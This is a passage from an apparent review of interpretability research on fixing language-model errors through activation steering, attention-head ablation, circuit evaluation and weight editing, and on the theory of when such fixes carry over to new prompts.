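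Researchers disagree about whether these effects should be called illusions. According to a published reply that Tanyel and Ayvaz quote, they can be "evidence of latent causal structure". The output does change, and someone repairing a model may welcome the larger effect. The results concern copying along trained directions. A direction computed as a difference between averages had about 0.88 times the effect of whole-state patching inside the models, so there is less reason to suspect that methods such as ITI have this problem. But Tanyel and Ayvaz did not test adding a fixed vector, as those methods do.

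### Important heads that may not be specific to the task

Researchers often explain a repair by saying that certain attention heads perform the task. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) tested this kind of claim on GPT-2 small. The model had to continue a repeated list of four words, for instance by writing "moon" after "river table glass moon. river table glass". Huang switched off each of the 144 heads in turn and measured how far the log-probability of the right word fell.

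The ranking of heads was almost the same on the discovery and held-out examples, with a rank correlation of 0.974. Switching off one of the top five heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, equivalent to multiplying the probability by 0.66. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random draws of either kind produced an average drop as large as that of the top five.

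Many studies of repairs lack these controls, which the heads passed easily. The controls show that the heads matter for copying words, but not that they matter more for copying than for other tasks. To test whether they do, Huang repeated the ablation on simple addition and subtracted that effect from the effect on copying. The difference was 0.139, compared with an average of 0.011 for random heads (p = 0.078). In a larger run that Huang had committed to reporting whatever the result, the difference fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274).

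The first run implies that switching off one of these heads also lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by about 0.27, roughly two-thirds of the effect on copying. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where a disturbance can affect almost any later computation. Removing such heads to fix one kind of error is therefore likely to cause damage elsewhere.

Addition is a poor comparison because GPT-2 small got none of the sums right, so it may have no addition procedure for the ablation to disrupt. A task the model can do would be a better control. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, ablating the selected heads affected copying much more than addition (p = 0.001), so the weak result in GPT-2 small may not apply to other models.

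Huang also found a mistake in an existing program that can invalidate a list of heads. GPT-2 places the outputs of all its heads side by side, then mixes them with one matrix. Setting one head's portion to zero before the mixing removes that head. The mistake is to zero the same portion after the mixing, which removes a bit of every head's output. In GPT-2 small, the two methods' results were almost unrelated (correlation 0.057), and they shared none of their top five heads.

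Even the correct version sets a head's output to zero, which may never happen in an ordinary run. Some of the measured effect could therefore come from the kind of divergence that Grant and colleagues describe. Huang did not repeat the tests with averages in place of zeros.

### Circuits that reproduce successes but miss errors

Researchers usually judge a circuit by whether it behaves like the full model when they disable everything else. The model answers most of the test prompts correctly, so the circuit may capture how the model succeeds but not what makes it fail. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) checked this by scoring correct and incorrect answers separately.

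Their main example is the published circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small for sentences like the one about John and Mary. The full model gave the wrong name on 225 of 26,000 new prompts. The circuit reproduced 99.34 percent of the model's correct answers but only 32 of its 225 errors (14.22 percent). It gave the right name on the other 193.

The circuit gives the same answer as the model on about 98.6 percent of all prompts, but this overall agreement does not show whether the circuit reproduces the model's errors. A rule that always chose the right name would reproduce none of those errors and still agree with the model on 99.1 percent of prompts.

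Zhang and colleagues then used separate examples to search for omitted heads that would bring the errors back. The extended circuit reproduced 169 of the 225 errors (75.11 percent). Its agreement with correct answers fell slightly, to 98.93 percent. Overall agreement rose by only about 0.1 points, so a standard evaluation would hardly have shown a difference between the two circuits.

The extension is large, with 63 additions that each restore a head's output at one kind of position. Adding random heads in the same pattern reproduced 17 to 41 percent of the errors, so some of the gain comes simply from restoring more of the model. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name, with the same loss of correct answers, reproduced only 20.44 percent.

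The additions also suggest what causes some of the errors. The original circuit includes heads that stop the model from choosing the repeated name. Zhang and colleagues found that information about the object being given (for example, the bone in "gave a bone to") could weaken this effect. When they replaced that information with information from a prompt whose object was "snack", the extended circuit chose the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. Someone designing a repair from the original circuit might strengthen the heads that copy the right name without considering the object's effect.

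Circuits found with other methods showed the same gap. On this task, when the disabled parts were replaced with averages, four circuits reproduced 97.3 to 99.5 percent of correct answers but only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of errors. The rarity of errors in the discovery data does not fully explain the gap. On science questions in Gemma-2-2b, 38 percent of the discovery examples were errors, yet one circuit reproduced only 54.4 percent of errors, compared with 80.3 percent of correct answers.

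Some of the difference arises because the model often chooses wrong answers by narrow margins, and any small disturbance can reverse such choices. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers chosen by equally narrow margins. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, agreement with correct answers fell from 80.0 to 46.7 percent, below the 54.9 percent for errors, but the gap remained on the task with two names. A circuit can also reproduce an error without using the mechanism that caused it, so Zhang and colleagues treat this test as necessary but not sufficient. The test may also have to be repeated for each template, since circuits can change with wording.

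### Finding where a fact is and choosing where to change it

Even a correct account of where a model does something may not show where to intervene. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this with permanent weight edits in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. To locate each fact, they added noise to the subject's name and measured how well restoring activations in a few neighbouring layers recovered the correct answer. They then edited the feed-forward weights in various layers to replace the fact with a false one, such as that a university in Madrid is in Sweden.

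Edits did not tend to work better where restoring the activations had helped more, so the location of a fact was a poor guide to where to edit it. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between the two effects was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the location of the fact raised this to 94.8 percent.

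These figures make the case look stronger than it is, because the editing method averaged above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for location to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing and reinforcing facts, where success varied more. Location still never explained more than an extra 3.2 percent of the variation.

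They suggest that restoring activations shows where information is present in an ordinary run, while editing shows where a change can override it. An edit in one layer may override a fact that the model normally retrieves in another.

Later results vary by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers that mattered most for recalling facts were also the best to edit (correlation 0.98). In Dream, editing worked across a much wider range of layers, and the correlation was only 0.33. Even the high correlation in LLaDA does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares layers, whereas they compared facts within a layer.

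Agarwal and colleagues found a similar gap between locating a sign error and changing the sign with an inference-time intervention. They treated an error as well located if the strongest push towards the written sign came in the last quarter of the model's layers. Phi-4 met this standard on 97 percent of determinant errors and 100 percent of calculus errors. But subtracting the minus direction changed only about 4 percent of its held-out minus signs on each task, compared with 93 percent in Llama's calculus solutions. Before running the held-out test, they had predicted that the intervention would have little effect on Phi-4.

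However, that standard is loose. Phi-4 writes the sign across about 15 layers and usually scores it well above the alternative, so its sign errors could equally be called poorly located. The study supports the claim that knowing the approximate depth isn't enough more strongly than the claim that knowing the mechanism precisely wouldn't help.

Nobody yet has a reliable rule for predicting which locations will respond. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a study of failures in AI agents, proposed two rules for when editing only the located layers would work. One used the depth of the most influential layer, and the other used how much the direction for a decision overlapped with writing style. The researchers wrote both down in advance, and both failed on new model families.

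A small trial of an intervention may predict its effect better than measurements of the model's internals. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, tried to forecast whether steering would shift a model's preference between two answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, forecasts for Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.66 using the model's initial preferences and basic details of the test. Adding measurements of how well the steering direction separated the two answers raised the score to 0.68, and adding the response to a weak dose of the same intervention raised it to 0.80. A weak dose would be expected to predict the effect of a stronger one, but the separation measurements added little.

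### When a repair does not need an explanation

A repair can be useful even if nobody knows why it works. For example, Guo and colleagues' routing corrected most old-value errors in Llama-3.1-8B, although their attention measurements did not explain those errors. Grant and colleagues accept that a large enough test set is sufficient for many practical projects.

The claim is then only that, with fixed settings, the intervention corrects a measured share of errors and breaks a measured share of correct answers on a particular kind of input. Testing this claim doesn't require a control with random heads, because a repair that works equally well in random heads still works. The test must include ordinary inputs as well as failures, in about the proportions that users will send. Testing the minus-sign direction on correct solutions was enough to reject it as a general repair, without any theory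 of what it represents. The repair should also do better than simpler options, such as a reminder in the prompt.

Detecting rare harms requires a large test. To be 95 percent confident that an intervention breaks fewer than about 1 percent of the answers a model would otherwise get right, a researcher needs to test 299 such answers, sampled independently, and find none broken. For a limit of 0.1 percent, the number rises to 2,995. Neither limit covers kinds of input missing from the sample, where the intervention could have effects that the test did not trigger. Without a trustworthy explanation of why the intervention works, a developer therefore has to repeat the test after changing the prompts, the tools or the model.

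Jing and colleagues measured several things this claim requires. For each target question, they also tested closely related questions and general knowledge, and they used random directions to set the minimum change that counted. In the main study, the most successful kind of direction shifted the target without measurable damage in 12.3 percent of cases, compared with 8.9 percent for random directions.

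They then used the weak dose to decide, for each case, whether to intervene and how strongly. When the aim was to suppress an answer, the method did not intervene in 45 percent of cases, and damage to related questions fell to 1.8 percent, from 6.0 percent with one strength throughout. The benefit over never intervening was small for suppressing answers and indistinguishable from zero for reinforcing them.

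All these results are changes in the probabilities of two given answers. When the models wrote their own answers, the interventions sometimes altered the text but did not reliably correct wrong answers. Showing that a repair is useful therefore requires testing it on the answers users will see.

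## What theory says about when a fix carries over

Theory identifies the quantities that determine whether a fixed-vector repair works on a new prompt, and it explains why tests on the discovery examples may not reveal those quantities.

### How far a fixed vector moves the answer

Let the margin m be the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any wrong answer. The model's top answer is right if m is positive and wrong if m is negative. Adding a vector v with strength α to the activation h changes the margin to approximately

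m(h + αv) ≈ m(h) + α∇m(h)·v

The gradient ∇m(h) gives the rate at which the margin changes with each entry of the activation. Its dot product with v is the slope s, the change in margin per unit of strength. Tan, Chanin and colleagues measured steerability as a similar slope, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses the same definition.

A wrong answer with a positive slope s becomes correct once α exceeds −m/s. The same formula gives the strength at which a correct answer with a negative slope becomes wrong. Here are three invented inputs.

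| Input | Margin | Slope | Effect of the vector | Margin at α = 0.55 | Margin at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First error | −1 | 2 | Repaired above 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Second error | −1 | 0.4 | Repaired above 2.5 | −0.78 | 0.2 |
| Correct answer | 0.3 | −0.5 | Broken above 0.6 | 0.025 | −1.2 |

No single strength repairs both errors and preserves the correct answer.

Whether a vector transfers therefore depends on how margins and slopes combine on the new inputs. A developer who knows the right answers can estimate the margin and slope for each new input by running it twice, once without the vector and once with the vector at low strength. This is probably why Jing and colleagues could predict the effect of steering from a low-strength test.

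Slopes differ between inputs because the gradient depends on h, and the ideal change to the activation can differ too. *First-Order Steering* (2026), which converts small sets of trained weights into steering vectors, derives a first-order change for each input, then chooses the single fixed vector that fits these changes with the least squared error. This vector is their average, so it suits inputs whose changes are similar. This fits Braun's finding that agreement among the discovery examples predicts success.

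One solution is to choose a separate strength for each input. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) describes an earlier method, MERA, that does this by using a probe to predict the model's error. MERA steers only when the predicted error exceeds a threshold, and steers more strongly when that error is larger. In the example, strengths of 0.6, 2.6 and 0 would get all three answers right. But choosing 0 for the third input requires knowing that its answer is already correct. Also, no positive strength can fix an error whose slope is negative.

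### Where the straight-line approximation fails

The formula assumes that the margin changes in a straight line as the strength increases. A better approximation adds the curvature c of the margin along v:

m(h + αv) ≈ m(h) + αs + ½α²c

Suppose c is −0.1 for both errors in the table. The first error then needs a strength of 0.51 instead of 0.5. The second can't be repaired at any strength, because its margin peaks at −0.2, at a strength of 4. The same small curvature has little effect on an input that needs a weak intervention, but prevents the repair of one that needs a strong intervention.

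In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied this problem for attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of a patch without running it. They divide the size of the curvature term by the size of the straight-line estimate. When this ratio approaches 1, the error in the estimate may be as large as the estimate. In the example, the ratio is 0.01 for the first error at a strength of 0.5 and 0.31 for the second error at a strength of 2.5.

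They also proved a limit on the error that remains after adding the curvature term. For a patch that changes the activation by δ, it is at most

L‖δ‖³ / 6

where L limits how fast the curvature can change along the way. In practice they estimated L from three points on each path. The limit then held for 82 percent of the cases they checked in GPT-2 and 95 percent in Gemma-2-2B. With the true L it would always hold, so three points sometimes give too low a value.

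Most of the curvature comes from the layers after the edit. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the edited neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Researchers therefore can't tell whether the approximation is safe by examining only the edited component.

The softmax in later attention heads is one source of curvature. *AtP* (2024) notes that a straight line approximates attention weights especially badly near 0 and 1. Suppose a token has an attention weight of 0.01, and an intervention raises its score by 4.6. The straight-line estimate of the new weight is 0.056, but the true weight is 0.50. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate that a small weight w becomes large only after its score rises by about log(1/w), which is 4.6 here. A learned direction can produce a change of that size where whole-state patching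 does not, which helps explain the inflated effects they found.

Layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each block, is another plausible source. But *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed it from GPT-2 small, and attribution patching did not become more accurate.

Normalisation matters at very high steering strengths. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that adding a vector v, scaled by a strength α, at every position of a standard transformer makes the logits approach the same values for every prompt as α grows. Eventually αv becomes much larger than the rest of the residual stream, and the final normalisation leaves only the direction of v. A vector this strong therefore cannot correct errors on prompts that have different right answers.

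Taimeskhanov and colleagues' other proofs use a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. In this model, the steering strength at which a word's probability peaks varies with the context, which supports choosing the strength for each input. When the strength α is near zero, steering also raises the model's average prediction loss in proportion to α². They conclude that steering always harms overall performance. This follows from the simplified model's probabilities already being exactly right, so it need not hold for a model with errors to correct.

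They did find the same U-shaped loss curve around zero when they steered real language models and tested them on a million tokens of web text. So doubling a small steering strength roughly quadruples the increase in loss on general text, while the gain in margin only doubles under the straight-line formula.

The steering strengths that work can be far outside the natural variation in a model's activations. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested function vectors on prompts whose examples had shuffled answers. The tasks were changing verbs to the past tense in a Qwen model and translating into Spanish in a Llama model. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical difference between the model's activations with correct and shuffled examples. They produced 54 and 82 percent of the effect of copying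 the activations from the run with correct examples at every later layer. When scaled down to the length of that typical difference, they produced only 0.7 and 1.7 percent.

These figures allow a rough check of the approximation. In Qwen, 77 times 0.7 percent is 54 percent, which matches the measured effect. In Llama, 26 times 1.7 percent is 44 percent, about half the measured effect. The average response therefore seems roughly linear in Qwen but not in Llama, although the 0.7 and 1.7 percent figures are imprecise.

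*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a steered activation almost never equals any activation that a real prompt could produce. The two could still be almost identical, so the distance between them matters more than whether they match exactly. A more distant activation is more likely to activate a hidden pathway like the ones Grant and colleagues described.

### Different vectors that pass the same test

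A second problem is that the discovery examples leave most of the vector undetermined. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) showed that infinitely many vectors in different directions can have the same effect on the output under the linear approximation.

Their argument uses the Jacobian J, a matrix that gives how fast each logit changes with each entry of the activation. Take an activation with three entries and two logits, one for the right answer and one for the wrong answer. Suppose that on every tested prompt the rows of J are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and compare two vectors:

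v = (2, 0, 0)

v′ = (2, 0, −3)

Jv and Jv′ both equal (2, 0), so each vector raises the right answer's logit by 2 and leaves the other unchanged. The vectors differ by (0, 0, −3), which is in J's null space, the set of vectors that J maps to zero. Adding any vector in this set to v does not change the tested logits.

Now suppose the first row of J is (1, 0, 1) on a new kind of prompt. Jv is still (2, 0), but Jv′ is (−1, 0). If the margin was −1 before the intervention, v raises it to 1 and repairs the error, while v′ lowers it to −2. Only v transfers, even though the two vectors were indistinguishable on the tested prompts.

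The published proof assumes that the output changes smoothly enough with the activation to have a Jacobian, that the prompts vary enough to reveal the trait being steered, and that steering can affect the output at all. These assumptions do not guarantee that the Jacobian's null space contains anything except zero. A model has many more logits than activation entries, so every change to the activation could affect at least one logit.

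Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the null space is large in practice because activations in Llama-3.1-8B vary appreciably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. That figure describes how activations naturally vary, whereas the size of the null space depends on which changes to them leave the later layers' output the same. They acknowledge that they did not verify a connection between the two.

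A simpler version of the argument avoids this gap. If a developer checks only the margin on each of 200 prompts, the tests place 200 constraints on v, one for each slope. If v has 4,096 entries, it can still change along at least 3,896 dimensions without affecting any of those slopes.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) show in *Activation Flow* that a similar freedom exists for exact logits, without the straight-line approximation. They fitted vectors to 40 questions in models they had set up to answer wrongly. Vectors that reproduced the target logits exactly gave 92 percent accuracy on those questions but 61 percent on new ones. When they used only the five directions that most affected the logits, accuracy was 84 percent on the original questions and 85 percent on new ones, so an approximate fit to the discovery examples can generalise better than an exact one.

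Venkatesh and Kurapath write that more data cannot remove the ambiguity, because some directions affect no prompt. This is a problem for someone who wants to know which direction represents honesty, but not for a repair, because a direction that affects no prompt cannot make the repair fail on a new one. A repair can fail because of directions that have no effect on the tested prompts but affect later ones. Testing on prompts of the later kind can reveal them. In the example, adding one such prompt is enough to distinguish every pair of vectors.

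Their experiments are weaker evidence than the algebra. They steered two models towards five traits, such as formality, and then added random vectors perpendicular to the steering vector. Classifier scores for the traits changed by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, a change they treat as negligible.

In another test, the perpendicular vectors were as long as the steering vector, and adding them changed the logits a lot, so they were clearly not in the null space. For truthfulness in Qwen2.5-3B, steering alone moved the logits by a distance of 113, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by a further 118. The algebra implies that two equivalent vectors can stop being equivalent under a distribution shift, but Venkatesh and Kurapath did not observe this when they tested new topics and genres.

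### Predicting errors from features that cause the answer

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict which answers would be wrong after a distribution shift. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tasks whose mechanisms earlier research had at least partly identified. In the task with two names, a key variable is whether the right name comes first or second. They used DAS to find the part of the activation that carries this variable, then tested two ways of using that part to predict errors.

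Counterfactual simulation copies that part from the new prompt into several prompts the model already answers correctly. If the model chose the second name in the new prompt, it should choose the second name in those prompts too. The more often this happens, the more likely it is that the model used its normal mechanism on the new prompt, and the higher the method's estimate of the chance that its answer is right.

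Value probing trains a classifier to predict the variable's value from the same part of the activation. Its score is the classifier's confidence in the most likely value. Value probing takes less compute because it does not need the extra runs.

The table shows how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The confidence column gives the score of the best version Huang and colleagues tried, and the last column is for a probe trained to predict correctness from the prompt's final token.

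| Task and change to the prompts | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing | Model's confidence | Final-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names, from another language | 0.997 | 0.611 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Price within a range, new currency format | 0.856 | 0.777 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Factual recall, different examples in the prompt | 0.931 | 0.652 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| MMLU, added distractor | 0.810 | 0.774 | 0.770 | 0.694 |

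Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten shifted tests, but its advantage was less consistent on unchanged prompts. On the price task, the final-token probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation 0.907 before the currency format changed, but the probe's score then fell much further. Value probing was often less accurate than the model's own confidence.

Huang and colleagues also trained ordinary correctness probes on different parts of the activation, to separate the effect of the choice of features from that of the method. Probes on the causal variables did better than probes on background variables in seven of the ten shifted tests. This supports the claim that features with a causal role are more reliable under a shift, though they were not in every test.

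Predicting an error is easier than repairing it. A predictor only needs to estimate whether the margin is negative, but a repair also needs a direction that increases the margin and a suitable strength. If the model fails to work out which name comes first, counterfactual simulation can detect the failure but has no correct value to substitute.

Huang and colleagues found that some early-layer features had strong causal effects on a model's answers but were weak predictors of its errors, probably because the model computes them easily whether its final answer is right or wrong. Their methods could still help decide when to intervene, as the probe does in MERA.

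### Conditions for transfer

The conditions on margin, slope and strength are exact within the straight-line approximation. The reasons the slope should stay positive on new inputs are less certain. The theory and experiments suggest four conditions that make this likely, but nobody has proved that they are necessary or that together they are enough.

The first condition is that the same mechanism produces the error in new examples. Shih and colleagues give a clear example of an edit that works because the model keeps using one mechanism. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to write down the current state of a puzzle after each move, then changed the model's internal record of one state without changing the written text. In two versions of the puzzle, the main model applied the next move to the edited state in 80 and 91 percent of cases, compared with about 2 percent after random edits.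 When they changed the next move, the result changed to match. However, Guo and colleagues' routing results in Llama suggest that a fix can carry over even when the mechanism differs.

The second condition is that the activations contain the information needed for the right answer. Suppose two prompts have the same Jacobian, but the right answer is A on one and B on the other. A vector that raises A relative to B by 2 increases the right answer's margin by 2 on the first prompt and reduces it by 2 on the second. A fixed vector can correct both errors only if it has a different effect on the later layers for each prompt, which requires the activations to contain something that distinguishes the prompts.

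Later layers must also respond to the change in a similar way on new inputs. In another test, Shih and colleagues kept the task the same but reassigned the output labels. The unedited models used the new labels, but part of the steering effect still favoured the old ones. The vector was therefore partly promoting particular words, which helps only when those words are the correct answers.

If the gradient of the margin cannot change too quickly, a new input close to a discovery example is sure to have a similar slope. Suppose that the gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance between activations. A new activation h′ then has a slope of at least

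s(h) − K‖h′ − h‖‖v‖

and curvature lowers the steered margin by at most ½Kα²‖v‖². With s = 2, K = 0.1, a distance of 5, and a vector and strength of 1, the slope is at least 1.5. A margin of −1 therefore rises to at least −1 + 1.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, so the repair is certain to work. This is a real guarantee, unlike the one from Certified Circuits, which covers only the choice of components. But it requires a reliable value of K, and estimates from a few sampled points, like Zhang and Wang's for L, do not provide one.

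The last condition is that the intervention's strength suits the input. Even if the first three conditions hold, a new error with a more negative margin needs a stronger intervention, which may turn correct answers with negative slopes into errors.

In causal inference, transportability is the problem of determining when a causal effect measured in one setting will hold in another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, propose using transportability criteria to predict, before editing a model, which prompts the edit should work on. They list this as an open research question.
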